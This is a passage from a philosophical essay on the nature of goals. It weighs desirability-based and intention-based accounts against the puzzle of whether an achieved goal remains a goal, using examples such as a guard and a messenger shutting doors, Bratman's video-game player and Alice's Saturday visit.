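# What a goal is: intention, desirability and what happens to a goal once it is achieved

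## What counts as a goal, and why an achieved one is puzzling

A goal is something that an agent aims at, such as a shut door or a law degree. An agent is anything that acts, including people, companies, owls and computer programs. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all use goals to explain behaviour. For example, if Nora's goal is to drink some tea, and she believes the tea is in the cupboard, that explains why she is walking to the cupboard. These fields agree much less about what it is to have a goal. On one view, it depends on what the agent finds desirable, on another, on what it intends, and on a third, on what it is disposed to form intentions about. A good way to tell these views apart is to ask what each implies about an agent that has already got what it aimed at, because our ordinary ways of talking about such an agent conflict.

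### Belief, desire and intention

Most accounts of goals draw on belief, desire and intention. To believe something is to take it to be so. To desire something is to want it to be so, whether or not one decides to act. To intend something is to be committed to doing it or bringing it about, and this commitment guides the agent's planning and action from then on.

Desire is the loosest of these notions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a person who desires tea will typically make some, feel the urge to if she can't have it yet, enjoy the thought of it, and judge that tea seems like a good idea. Theories of desire differ over which of these effects is essential. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. A disposition is a tendency that shows itself only under the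 right conditions, as a glass on a shelf is fragile although it breaks only if someone drops it. So Janet can desire a yellow mango even though she isn't willing to go shopping just now, because she would get one if it were more convenient. Desires can also go for long stretches without having any effect. Ben may want new skates for two or three months and think about them only now and then. Philosophers call his desire a standing one, and call it occurrent when it is affecting what he thinks, feels or does.

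Intention adds a commitment that desire can lack. Someone who gets up and makes breakfast may still want very much to be back in bed without intending to go back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates intending to do something in the future, acting with a further intention, and doing something intentionally. Intention for the future matters most here because it seems possible without any behaviour. A reviewer, for example, can intend to write a book review before she has opened the book. Most writers treat intention as a state of mind, but some followers of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it.

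Desires and intentions differ from beliefs in what philosophers call direction of fit. Beliefs have to match the world, whereas the world has to match desires and intentions. Suppose a door is open. If I believe it is shut, my belief is mistaken, and I correct the mismatch by changing my mind. If I want it to be shut, there need be nothing wrong with my desire, and I correct the mismatch by shutting the door. The encyclopedia's entry on desire compares beliefs to statements and desires to commands, but reports that philosophers have not agreed on what the comparison amounts to. Perhaps the world *ought* to conform to our desires, or perhaps desires just tend to cause the world to conform. On either reading, an achieved desire is puzzling, because once the door is shut, the world already matches the desire and there is nothing left for it to change.

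### Content, attitude and specification

The word "goal" can mean what an agent aims at, the agent's state of aiming at it, or a requirement that somebody else has written down.

A goal's content is the state of affairs or course of events that an agent aims at. *Goal-Directedness*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, uses "goal" in this sense when it defines a goal as a world-state that an agent tries to achieve. Contents are often more exact than the words we use for them. "Nora wants tea" leaves open whether she wants to own a cup of tea or drink one, and whether she wants it soon or someday, but normally only one of the four combinations would satisfy her. A content can hold or fail to hold, and it doesn't belong to any particular agent, so many agents can aim at the same one.

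The goal attitude is the agent's state of having that content as its goal, and it can begin and end. *Relation GOAL*, an entry in a formal catalogue of concepts from the Italian research institute ISTC-CNR, defines a goal as an attitude of this kind, directed at something that could become true if some action is initiated. Hobbs and Gordon's *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology* separates content from attitude by using one set of symbols for having a thing and another for wanting it. Flipping a switch causes the light to go on, but wanting the light on causes a person to want to flip the switch. A theory with only one kind of "goal" could not state both facts, because causation among the contents runs in the opposite direction from causation among the wants.

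A goal can also be a specification. In *Initial States and Goals*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a goal is part of the description of a planning problem, such as a proposition that must be true when the plan has run. The planner need not want anything. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, point out that a programmer could give a software agent only ready-made plans that happen to produce the right outcome. The goals would then only specify how the agent should behave. On their account, for the agent to have a goal of its own, it must have an attitude that represents outcomes it prefers, has chosen to put effort into bringing about, and can use in its decisions. Similarly, an employer can write "lock up at six" on a noticeboard without the employee ever adopting it as a goal.

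### Three claims that cannot all be true

A messenger shuts a door and sees that it is shut. Is having the door shut still her goal? The following claims each look reasonable, but together they imply contradictory answers.

(a) To have a goal is to be set on bringing something about.

(b) No one is set on bringing about what they believe already holds.

(c) An achieved goal is still the agent's goal.

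Claim (c) implies that the messenger still has the goal that the door be shut, so (a) implies that she is set on bringing it about that the door is shut. But she can see that it is shut, so (b) implies that she is not set on bringing that about. These conclusions contradict each other, so at least one of the three claims must be rejected or reworded.

Claim (a) separates a goal from a mere preference. Van Riemsdijk and her co-authors first tried defining a goal as an attitude that represents preferred ways for things to go. They found this too weak, since an agent with a goal typically doesn't just wait and hope, so they added the clause about effort.

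The case for (b) starts from a point in the logic of action. In *Act and Ability*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright observes that opening a door changes a world in which the door is closed into one in which it is open, so there is no opportunity to open it unless it is closed to begin with: "One cannot open an open door." This is a point about what agents can do, whereas (b) is about what they can be set on doing, and the two can differ. A man who wrongly thinks an open door is closed may well be set on opening it. Once he notices his mistake, though, it is hard to see how he could still be set on opening it, which is why (b) is stated in terms of belief. A similar claim about desire, that nobody can desire what they believe is already so, is called the death of desire principle.

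How the goal's content came true makes no difference to this. Hobbs and Gordon distinguish succeeding from lucking out. A student lucks out if he studies for the final exam, gets a zero, and passes only because the professor gives everyone an A in political protest. He has what he wanted, but not through his own efforts. Once he learns of the A, he can no longer be set on passing, just like a student who earned the grade.

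The support for (c) comes from the way people talk. Someone who set herself three goals for the year and has reached two will say that two of her goals are achieved, and she still counts three in all. "Achieved" seems to describe a goal she has, as "paid" describes a bill, whereas "former" in "former president" means that the person is no longer president. But we also say that passing the course *was* her goal, which suggests that it has lapsed. This evidence is weaker than the support for (a) and (b), and if usage were the only consideration, we could give up (c) and lose little.

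The difference between content and attitude does not remove the clash by itself either. The content is still there after success, since the messenger aimed at a shut door and the door is now shut. But under (c), a shut door is still *her* goal. This is a claim about her attitude, and (a) and (b) together rule that attitude out.

### The guard and the messenger

Claim (c) looks stronger when we compare two agents. Suppose a guard and a messenger each find a door open and shut it. Both then stay where they are, the guard on duty and the messenger waiting for a reply. If the wind blew both doors open, the guard would shut his again and the messenger would leave hers open. As long as the air is still, they behave alike, each standing near a shut door. Yet most people would say that the guard still has the goal of the door's being shut, and would hesitate to say the same of the messenger.

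On von Wright's analysis, the guard is not keeping his door shut on a calm day. Von Wright counts keeping a door closed as an act, distinct from closing it although both leave the door closed, but an agent can perform that act only if the door would otherwise open. On a calm day the door would stay shut anyway, so the guard has nothing to prevent, and he is no more acting on his door than the messenger is on hers. The difference between them, whatever it is, lies in what they *would* do.

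The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used a similar case in 1978, and Di Nucci revives it in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*. A driver lets his car coast downhill, is satisfied with its speed and direction, and never touches the controls. Frankfurt held that the car's movement is still under the driver's guidance, because he was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and in a position to do so. Frankfurt and Di Nucci are asking what makes a movement an action, not what makes something a goal, and the car is moving while the door is at rest. But the case makes it plausible that an agent can stand in a real, practical relation to an outcome without contributing to it.

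Two standard terms from computer science seem to fit the two doors. An achievement goal is a goal that something become true at some time, and a maintenance goal is a goal that something stay true throughout a period. (Usage varies a little. The planning textbook reserves "achievement goal" for what must be true at the end of the plan, and uses "transient goal" for what need only become true at some point along the way.) The messenger had an achievement goal, and the guard has a maintenance goal. The guard's goal is the type that van Riemsdijk and colleagues call reactive, where the agent "waits for things to go wrong and then fixes them". A stricter maintenance goal, that the door never open at all, would fail permanently if a gust blew the door open once.

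These terms describe the guard well, but they don't settle whether the messenger still has her goal once she has achieved it. They only postpone the same question for the guard. If his goal is that the door stay shut until dawn, then at midnight he has not yet achieved it, and there is still something for him to be set on. At dawn, when the door has stayed shut and his shift is over, we can ask whether he still has that goal.

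### What a definition has to do

A definition of "goal" should first fit the way people use the word, including the talk of achieved goals that creates the puzzle. Hobbs and Gordon, who set out to describe how people think they think, note that people readily attribute agency to trees, volcanoes and hurricanes. A definition can treat that as a figure of speech, but we would need a stronger reason to accept a definition under which nobody has ever had an achieved goal.

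A definition of a goal should also exclude things that resemble goals. Some are wishes a person cannot act on, such as wanting never to have been born, or wanting a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. Others are side effects. The encyclopedia's entry on intention describes a man paid to pump water into a house's cistern, who carries on after he realises that the water is poisoned. The entry holds that he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires their harm. If the poison turned out to be harmless, he would not look for a stronger one. So a definition that counted everything an agent does intentionally as its goal would be too wide. So would one that counted every tendency to produce an outcome, since a woman who tends to stutter need not have stuttering as her goal.

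Another question is when a goal starts and ends. Ben's goal of owning new skates presumably survives a night's sleep, and a software agent may suspend one goal while it attends to a more urgent one. It is harder to say when a goal ends. It might end when its content comes true, when the agent notices that it has, or only when the agent gives it up, and these can happen at different times. Suppose the messenger walks away believing that her door is shut, but the latch never caught and the door is open. She is doing nothing about it. We should be able to tell from a definition whether she still has the goal.

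Finally, the definition should apply to non-human agents. In Hobbs and Gordon's example, General Motors has the goal of selling cars and makes plans for doing so, which individual people and machines carry out. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the others. Requiring felt wanting would exclude General Motors, but requiring only behaviour that tends towards some outcome would again include the hurricane and, on a calm day, would not distinguish the guard from the messenger.

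## Goals as states the agent finds desirable

One way to tell a goal from something an agent merely brings about is to ask whether the agent sees anything good in it. The man who pumps poisoned water into the cistern sees something good in his wages but presumably nothing good in the inhabitants' deaths, which would explain why earning his wages is one of his goals and killing the inhabitants is not. On the evaluative view, to desire something is to represent it as good, and to have it as a goal is to desire it. The main rival is the motivational view, the widely held theory that desires are dispositions to act.

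### The guise of the good

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who says that he wants a saucer of mud. People will ask him what for. If he replies that he just wants it, they won't understand him until he describes the mud as desirable in some way. He might say that he enjoys the feel of it, or would like to have something to call his own. Once he has given a description like that, the questions can stop. For Anscombe, the man only has to see some good in what he wants. He can be wrong about it, and the good doesn't have to be moral.

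The guise of the good is the claim that nobody desires a thing without seeing some good in it. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in the *Introduction* to their collection *The Nature of Desire*, trace it at least to Plato and point out that it is weaker than the evaluative view. Wanting a swim might always involve seeing something good in swimming but consist in something else, such as an inclination to jump in the river.

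To "see some good" in a thing could mean believing that it is good, or that it appears good. Graham Oddie, in a chapter of the collection, rejects the belief version, since people can want what they believe to be bad and can want things whose value they have no opinion about. He argues instead that to desire something is for it to appear good in some way, whatever one believes about it. In a familiar optical illusion, two lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. Similarly, another drink can look good to someone who firmly believes it would be bad for him.

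Oddie supports this with an example adapted from Warren Quinn. A demon has planted a chip in Radioman's brain that makes him turn on any nearby radio he believes he can turn on. He doesn't like the noise or enjoy turning the radios on, and he would be just as happy if radios didn't exist. On the simplest motivational view he wants the radios to be on, but he denies it, and it seems perverse to contradict him. Radiowoman behaves exactly as he does, but she does it because a radio's being on seems good to her, and she is satisfied when one comes on. Oddie concludes that only she has a desire. She may have no good reason to act on it, but her behaviour makes sense given how things seem to her. If she learnt that a demon had given her the desire, she should trust it no more than I trust the look of the two lines.

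The Radioman example is a good objection to the simplest motivational view, but it doesn't establish that the important thing he lacks is an appearance of value. He also gets no satisfaction from the radios and does nothing to make sure radios are within reach. Any of these three absences might be the important one. Lauria thinks that a desire presents its object as what ought to be, which is not quite the same as presenting it as good.

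Oddie also argues from the view, held by some philosophers, that a thing is good if and only if it is fitting to favour it. He asks what favouring must be if that view is true. Suppose a demon will bring about a disaster unless you admire him. You ought to admire him, but he isn't admirable, so a fitting attitude can't simply be one that you ought to have. Oddie takes it to be one that represents its object accurately. Now consider a universe that contains happy egrets and in which nobody ever favours anything. This state of affairs has some value, so some degree of favour must fit it. But favouring it can't require believing that it obtains, because anyone who favoured it would then have to believe that nobody favours anything. An appearance of goodness meets both conditions, because it can be accurate or inaccurate, and a state of affairs can appear good to someone who doesn't believe that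 it obtains. Oddie infers that desire, understood as such an appearance, is the fitting response to what is good. Those who reject the premise about goodness and fitting attitudes needn't accept this conclusion. Oddie takes the problem of goods that nobody is around to favour from Krister Bykvist, who raised it to refute that premise.

The evaluative view may also seem too demanding for animals. Rats want to get away from cats, but they probably have no concept of goodness. Oddie replies that a bowl can look empty to his cat even if the cat has no concept of emptiness, and that it can look unsatisfactory in the same way. This is plausible for creatures that perceive things, but it doesn't apply to General Motors, which has no perceptions.

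### Wanting without valuing

Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, in another chapter of the collection, reply that someone can desire something without evaluating it as good at the time. They agree that desires and evaluations influence each other. Someone who wants a car with a large boot will rate cars accordingly, and someone who rates a film highly may come to want to see it again.

They argue that the belief version wrongly excludes people who want something they judge to be bad, aren't sure is any good, or have formed no view about. Daniel Friedrich, another contributor, points out that it counts against a theory if it attributes beliefs to people who explicitly disavow them. This is a problem for anyone who insists that all of these people believe, deep down, that the thing is good.

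Their objection to the appearance version concerns standing desires. Most people want to live a long and healthy life, even when they are dreamlessly asleep and nothing appears to them. If a desire were an appearance, it would lapse every night. This objection is more serious for goals than for desires in general, because people typically keep a goal for months or years. One possible answer is Friedrich's suggestion that an unconscious desire can make sense of an action through its links to conscious episodes in which the person sees the desired thing in a favourable light. This seems to me to describe many long-term goals correctly, but it makes the evaluative view partly dispositional, since the sleeper's goal would consist in how things *would* strike her if she thought about them.

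Döring and Eker also think that the evaluative view is badly motivated. Its supporters want to explain how a desire can make sense of an action, as Radiowoman's does, instead of merely causing it. Döring and Eker argue that adding an evaluation to the desire does not help explain this.

### Preferences, utilities and rewards

Formal theories usually work with "better" instead of "good". Oddie does the same when he describes desire in its broadest sense, in which to desire something is to prefer that it be so rather than not. A preference ordering ranks the outcomes that matter to an agent, and a utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher than another outcome's exactly when the agent prefers it. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by the outcome's probability and adds the results.

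Suppose Nora assigns a utility of 10 to drinking tea, 7 to drinking coffee and 0 to drinking nothing, and has time to look for only one drink. She knows where the coffee is, but there is an even chance that the tea has run out. Looking for tea has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and fetching the coffee has a utility of 7, so she fetches the coffee. Coffee now seems to be her goal, although she would rather have tea. Nothing in the utility function marks it as her goal. Adding 100 to every utility also wouldn't change any of her choices, so no particular number separates desirable outcomes from the rest.

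Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, give a narrower account. They ask how a robot that starts without goals could acquire some, and they define a goal as an equivalence set of world states that an agent, in a given situation, desires to achieve by its own action. The states are equivalent because they differ only in ways that don't matter. If a robot's goal is to have its hand at a certain point, any state with the hand there will do, whatever the temperature of the room. Getting more and more reward is not a goal on this definition, because there is no definite point at which the agent has achieved it. A sunny day isn't one either, because the agent can't bring it about.

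The desire in this definition comes from a reward or value system, and Rolf and Asada treat goals as compact descriptions of what that system favours. In their model, the reward for taking action *a* in context *c* is

r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e_c(c) + e_a(a)

Here h(c) is the goal that the context selects, such as the position of a cup, and f(a) is the outcome of the action, such as where the robot's hand ends up. The first term is a penalty equal to the square of the distance between them. If the hand stops 3 centimetres from the cup, the penalty is 9, and if it reaches the cup, 0. Each of the remaining terms depends only on the context or only on the action, so they can include, for example, a penalty for large movements.

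Rolf and Asada argue that any reward or value function can take this form, which would allow a robot that receives only rewards to extract goals from them. This is useful for building a robot but less helpful for deciding what a goal is. If we can rewrite every reward function in terms of goals, doing so for a particular agent doesn't show that the agent has goals in any further sense.

Pei Wang's *The self-organization of goals* describes NARS, a reasoning system in which every event has a desire-value. This is the truth-value of the statement that the event is desired, and it is separate from the truth-value of the statement that the event occurs. For example, NARS can have strong evidence that a door is open and equally strong evidence that an open door is not desired. When NARS derives a new goal from an old one, it uses the new goal to adjust the event's desire-value before committing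 to it, because an operation that serves the old goal might ruin something more important. Only events with significantly high desire-values become goals that NARS pursues, and when two of them conflict, the one with the higher desire-value takes priority.

Defining a goal by its desire-value would be circular, because a desire-value measures how desirable an event is given the goals NARS already has. Those goals derive ultimately from what Wang calls original goals, which somebody has imposed on the system from outside. His account therefore explains how some goals make others desirable, but not what made the original ones goals.

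### Visiting a sick friend

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, derive desires, goals and intentions from a single ranking of outcomes that the agent finds acceptable. In their example, Alice is deciding what to do on Saturday afternoon. She would most like to visit her friend John. Failing that she would visit her parents, and failing that she would watch a film at home. They write this as a rule:

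saturday ⇒ visit John ⊙ visit parents ⊙ watch film

The symbol ⊙ means roughly "or, if that is not possible". If John is sick, a second rule applies, under which Alice would rather not visit him or, if she does, would keep the visit short. Visiting John and not visiting him are then both acceptable outcomes, and if neither rule has priority, she desires both. But Alice hasn't seen John for a long time and has recently seen her parents, so she gives priority to the Saturday rule and no longer counts as desiring not to visit him.

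In this logic, every outcome in a rule that applies is a desire, unless a stronger rule favours its opposite. A goal is the most preferred desire in a sequence. An intention is the most preferred outcome that the agent's beliefs don't rule out, and a social intention must also not violate any norm. With John sick at home, Alice's goal under the Saturday rule is to visit him, and her goal under the second rule is to keep the visit short. Governatori and colleagues then vary the story. In one variation John is away in hospital. In another he is well but confined to his home for a minor crime, and the law forbids visitors for the first two months. The Saturday rule gives these results:

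| Situation | Goal | Intention | Social intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| John is sick at home | visit John | visit John | visit John |
| John is away in hospital | visit John | visit parents | visit parents |
| John is at home and the law forbids visits | visit John | visit John | visit parents |

When John is in hospital, Alice's goal is still to visit him, although she believes she can't and is planning to see her parents instead. "Goal" here means whatever she ranks first, even if she can do nothing about it. Rolf and Asada would not count this as a goal. This meaning also conflicts with claim (a), that to have a goal is to be set on bringing something about. The logic's term "intention" is closer to what Alice is set on.

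Even these intentions don't fit the three claims neatly. An agent's beliefs remove an outcome from her intentions only if they imply that it is false, so she can still intend an outcome that she believes already holds, which claim (b) rules out. Governatori and colleagues describe an agent who commits herself to such an outcome because she is "guaranteed to be successful".

### Too many goals and too few

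Many states that an agent finds desirable are not among its goals. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, discusses an example of Fred Feldman's in which Lois is taking some children around a museum. She hears a visitor remark how horrible it would be to be eaten by one of the dinosaurs, and thinks that she wouldn't want that either. If Lois ranked everything she wanted that day, not being eaten by a dinosaur would come at or near the top, and she would pay more for it than for almost anything else. Yet it is not one of her goals, because dinosaurs are extinct and she doesn't need to do anything to avoid being eaten by one.

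It is harder to say whether people also pursue things they don't find good. Justin Gosling, whom Heathwood quotes, describes sitting in his room and badly wanting to go for a walk. He then gets a note from a deeply depressed acquaintance who relies on his company, and with a sinking heart he spends the afternoon trying to cheer the man up. He says afterwards that he did not want to visit at all. But nobody forced him to go, so it is also natural to say that he must have wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk.

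Heathwood solves this by distinguishing two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, to want something is to be disposed to try to get it, and the strength of a want depends on what the person would choose. Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get" fits this sense. In this sense, nobody can do something voluntarily without wanting to do it. In the other sense, to want something is to be genuinely attracted to it, which involves finding it appealing and tending to view the prospect with pleasure. Gosling wanted to visit his acquaintance only in the behavioural sense, and was attracted only to the walk. Heathwood draws the distinction to argue that we benefit only from getting what attracts us, but it applies to goals as well. Gosling's goal that afternoon was obviously to cheer the man up, which did not attract him, so a goal need not be something that attracts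 the agent.

One could reply that Gosling judged the visit good because it was his duty, even though it had no appeal for him. I think this is right, but it relies on the belief version of the guise of the good, which Oddie rejects. Oddie could say instead that duty also appears good, though with less feeling. But if "appearing good" covers whatever moves someone to act, it is hard to say what Radioman lacks.

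Derek Parfit's example of an addict is a harder case for the view. The addict wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection that will be neither pleasant nor painful. In Parfit's version, going without it for an hour would become extremely painful, so perhaps the addict sees some good in avoiding that pain. But if there were no such pain and he still set money aside and crossed the city every morning to buy the drug, he would be planning for the injection in a way that Radioman never plans for radios. It would be odd to deny that getting the injection was his goal just because he saw nothing good in it.

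The same ambiguity affects utility functions. Economists and decision theorists tend to use the behavioural sense, which Heathwood attributes partly to choices being easier to measure than attraction. In this sense, a utility function represents what an agent would choose and may contain no information about what the agent finds good.

### From desirable to pursued

If much that is desirable is never pursued, a theory that starts from desirability needs something more to pick out the goals. A desirability threshold, as in NARS, is not enough, because Lois's wish not to be eaten by a dinosaur would pass any threshold we could reasonably set, yet it isn't one of her goals. Someone can also have the goal of throwing away an old bus ticket, which is hardly desirable at all, without having many much more desirable things as goals. Thresholds also allow outcomes that exclude each other. If the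 threshold is 0.7, and Gosling's walk scores 0.9 and the visit 0.8, both pass, although he has time for only one. Picking the higher score would make the walk his goal, but he chose the visit. We could say that the visit must really have scored higher, but then we would only be inferring the score from his choice.

A choice step does better. It would first have to remove outcomes that the agent can't affect, which handles the cases of Lois and the dinosaur, and then select among outcomes that compete. Rolf and Asada include a step like this when they propose that each system within an agent has only one active goal at a time, which the context determines. Finally, the selection has to last while the agent acts on it. If Gosling compared the walk with the visit again every time he smelled the country air, he might never reach his acquaintance's door.

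If a goal must also be chosen, though, desirability no longer seems to be what makes something a goal. Suppose Alice finds visiting John and visiting her parents equally desirable, but can do only one. She picks John. Visiting him is now her goal and visiting her parents is not, although both visits are just as desirable as before. Their desirability explains why she considered them, but it took her decision to make one of them her goal.

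The guard and the messenger may likewise find a shut door equally desirable, so the evaluative view cannot explain why only the guard still seems to have the goal that his door be shut.

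## Goals as intentions

When Alice decides to visit John, she forms an intention to visit him. If her decision made the visit her goal, perhaps a goal is something that an agent intends. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* (Núñez, 2020) describes philosophers who think so, and who take intending something to mean having settled on pursuing it. This account fits the cases that were awkward for the evaluative view. Lois doesn't intend to avoid being eaten by a dinosaur, however much she would hate it, and Gosling intended to cheer up his acquaintance although the visit didn't attract him. Whether the account fits achieved goals depends on what an intention is and how long it lasts.

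### What an intention adds to a desire

In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson held that an intention adds nothing to a desire and a belief. Suppose Nora opens the cupboard with the intention of making tea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, Davidson thought that "the intention of making tea" described what she was doing in terms of her reason for it, and did not refer to a further state of her mind. Her reason was that she was in favour of doing things that would help her make tea, and she believed that opening the cupboard was one of them.

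This account doesn't cover a reviewer who intends to write about a book she hasn't opened. She hasn't yet acted on that intention, so there is no action to describe in terms of a reason. Davidson called this pure intending, and by 1978 he accepted that intention is a state of mind in its own right. He also argued that people who are already acting are in the same state. When the reviewer types her first sentence, most of the review is still ahead of her, and she has the same intention to finish it that she had the night before.

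Davidson identified intending to act with an "all-out" judgement that the action is desirable. Someone may think that the fine weather counts in favour of a walk and that her deadline counts against it. She makes an all-out judgement when she moves from weighing these considerations to judging that the walk is desirable. Davidson added that nobody can intend to do what they believe is impossible.

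His new account is a version of the evaluative view, and it has the same trouble with ties. Michael Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, points out that people sometimes settle on one of several equally attractive options. If Alice can intend to visit John only when she judges it better than visiting her parents, she can't choose between the visits when she ranks them equally. If she only has to judge it no worse, she could intend both visits while knowing that she has time for one. The encyclopedia reports Eugene Chislenko's reply that someone facing a tie can drift until one option stands out, as a donkey between two identical bales of hay may find itself slightly closer to one. But drifting doesn't help with options that are too different to count as equally good, such as two careers, because a slightly higher salary in one may still not make it the better choice.

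People also seem able to intend what they judge to be worse. A smoker can conclude that he ought to quit and still decide to keep smoking. Davidson answered that the smoker judges only that the considerations he has in mind favour quitting, while judging all-out that smoking is better. According to the encyclopedia, few philosophers have found this convincing.

### Intentions as parts of plans

Bratman's theory, which the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque later developed into a logic, starts from the fact that people plan. They settle questions in advance because they can't think everything through at the moment of acting, and because they have to fit what they do now with what they and other people will do later. Suppose Alice decides on Monday to visit John on Saturday. She treats the question as closed unless something important changes, and starts to work out how to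 get there. If a colleague suggests a trip to the coast on Saturday, she sees that she must turn it down or give up the visit. A desire to see John need not have any of these effects, even if it is her strongest desire.

An agent who plans in this way is subject to a norm of means-end coherence. If she intends an end, and believes she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, then she ought to intend the means or give up the end. For example, if Alice believes she won't reach the hospital unless she decides to book a taxi, she can't rationally keep intending to visit John without intending to book one.

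Her intentions should also be consistent. Bratman calls them weakly consistent if they could all fit into a single plan that doesn't contradict itself, and strongly consistent if that plan is also consistent with her beliefs. Suppose Alice intends to stay with John until one o'clock and to have lunch with her parents at a quarter past. These intentions are weakly consistent, but she believes the drive takes an hour, so they aren't strongly consistent and she should revise them. Desires don't have to meet this standard. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish his paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both.

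In Bratman's view, deciding to do something does not give an agent an extra reason to do it. If it did, she could make a foolish plan sensible just by adopting it. He originally defended the norms of intention on the grounds that agents who follow them tend to get more of what they want. Other philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, doubt that there are any such norms beyond the reasons for and against particular actions.

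### What success does to an intention

While the messenger's door is open, she intends to shut it. She walks over to it, looks for the handle, and declines to carry a parcel that would take both hands. Once she sees that the door is shut, she has nothing left to do and no means left to look for. The intention doesn't rule out any of her other plans either, since even a plan to open the door a minute later is consistent with her having shut it. On Bratman's theory, it is effects like these that make a state an intention, so a state with none of them would not be one. Her success therefore discharges her intention, as a payment discharges a debt. (An agent who changes her mind also stops intending, but she has not discharged the intention.)

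If the latch never caught, the messenger has stopped working because she believes the door is shut, even though she hasn't done what she intended. A person can also do what they intend without noticing. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who intends to skip breakfast and skips it only because he forgets about it.

Doubt, on the other hand, is compatible with intention. Bratman describes intending to stop at a bookshop on his way home, although he knows he tends to cycle on "automatic pilot" and may well forget. He doesn't believe he will stop, but he still plans to. Likewise, if the messenger isn't sure the latch caught, she can still intend to get the door shut, and she may go back to check.

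Núñez quotes an example from John Broome in which you intend to fly to Venice tomorrow and have to wake at six to do so. Your neighbour's donkey wakes you at six every morning. Broome concludes that you don't need to intend to wake at six, because you believe it will happen anyway. This is weaker than claim (b), that no one is set on bringing about what they believe already holds. A nervous traveller could still intend to wake at six and set an alarm in case the donkey is ill. But someone who can see that a door is shut can't take a similar precaution to ensure that it is shut *now*. She could intend to *keep* it shut, but that is a different intention.

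*Disjunctivism about Intending* reports that most philosophers think of intentions as plan-like states, a view it disputes. The link between success and the end of an intention doesn't depend on that view. It also holds if, as some of Anscombe's followers think, to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, because someone who has completed an act is no longer on the way to completing it.

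If goals are intentions, claims (a) and (b) are true, but claim (c), that an achieved goal is still the agent's goal, is false. On this view, someone who set herself three goals for the year and has reached two now has only one goal.

### Aiming at two targets

One independent reason to doubt that every goal is an intention comes from an example Bratman devised against what he calls the Simple View, on which anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it. Many people find this view obvious. *Contrastive Intentions* traces its appeal partly to the thoughts that we choose what we do intentionally and that choosing to do something involves forming an intention to do it.

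Bratman begins with a player guiding a missile towards a target in a video game. The game is difficult and the player doubts he will succeed, but he is skilled and hits the target in just the way he was trying to. He hits it intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. This is unobjectionable, because people can intend things they doubt they will manage.

Now suppose the player is ambidextrous and plays two of these games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. But he was trying just as hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same doubts, so if he intended to hit one, he intended to hit both. These intentions are consistent, since he might have hit both targets.

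Finally, suppose the player knows the games are linked so that both machines shut down if he is about to hit both targets at once. He gets a reward for hitting either target, but he can't hit both. He still decides to aim at both, which can be a good strategy. If each shot has an independent 30 per cent chance of being on target, aiming at one target gives him a 30 per cent chance of the reward, while aiming at both gives him a 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 per cent chance of hitting exactly one.

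Suppose he hits target 1. By the same reasoning as before, the Simple View implies that he intended to hit target 1 and intended to hit target 2. But he knew that he couldn't hit both, so these intentions would not be strongly consistent and he would be irrational to have them. Since his strategy was reasonable, Bratman concludes that he didn't intend to hit either target. Perhaps he only intended to *try* to hit each of them, which he knew he could do.

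The player in Bratman's example intentionally hits target 1, not just one or other of the two targets. He watches each target separately and adjusts his aim at each to what he sees. He also stops trying to hit target 1 because he sees that he has hit that target, much as the messenger stops when she sees that her door is shut. By contrast, Bratman accepts that when someone fires a single gun at a pair of targets in the hope of hitting one or the other, all they do intentionally is hit one of the two.

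These are also good reasons to say that hitting target 1 was one of the player's goals. If it was, and he didn't intend to hit it, then goals are not intentions. But this argument relies on the norm of strong consistency, which someone who identifies goals with intentions can reject. In the argument that Núñez reports, the player can rationally have both goals, and to have a goal is to intend it. He can therefore rationally have both intentions, so the norm must be wrong.

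Núñez proposes a weaker norm that people who accept this argument could adopt. It forbids an agent to intend two things if she believes that *intending* one of them would prevent the other. The player doesn't believe this, since he may well miss target 1 even if he intends to hit it. If target 1 were so easy that he was sure to hit it once he intended to, he would believe that intending to hit it would prevent him from hitting target 2, so intending both would be irrational. Núñez doesn't claim that this norm should replace the stronger one.

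The weaker norm seems to permit too much. Suppose a woman applies for a job in Leeds and a job in Bristol. She knows she could take only one, and she isn't confident of being offered either. She can sensibly aim at both. The weaker norm also permits her to intend to work in Leeds and intend to work in Bristol, because intending to work in Leeds won't get her the job there. But if she intended to work in Leeds, she would start looking for a flat there and refuse to sign a lease in Bristol. She does neither until she knows which job she has. She is pursuing both jobs without planning on either, and a theory should distinguish these attitudes.

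The encyclopedia describes Hugh McCann's objection that Bratman has to introduce too many states that resemble intentions. Bratman does need one more, and he later explained what the player is doing in terms of a "guiding desire" to hit each target. But ordinary speech already calls what the player is aiming at a "goal", so the addition is only a minor problem.

### Twenty cathedrals

The player isn't planning on hitting either target. *A Preface Paradox for Intention* (Goldstein, 2016) describes a traveller who does plan on each of her visits, even though she knows she can't make them all. Susan wants to see twenty cathedrals in Europe. Each charges for admission, and she can afford only nineteen tickets. But she is quite sure that a strike or a special event will keep her out of at least one. So she works out when and how to get to each of the twenty, and plans to skip at least one.

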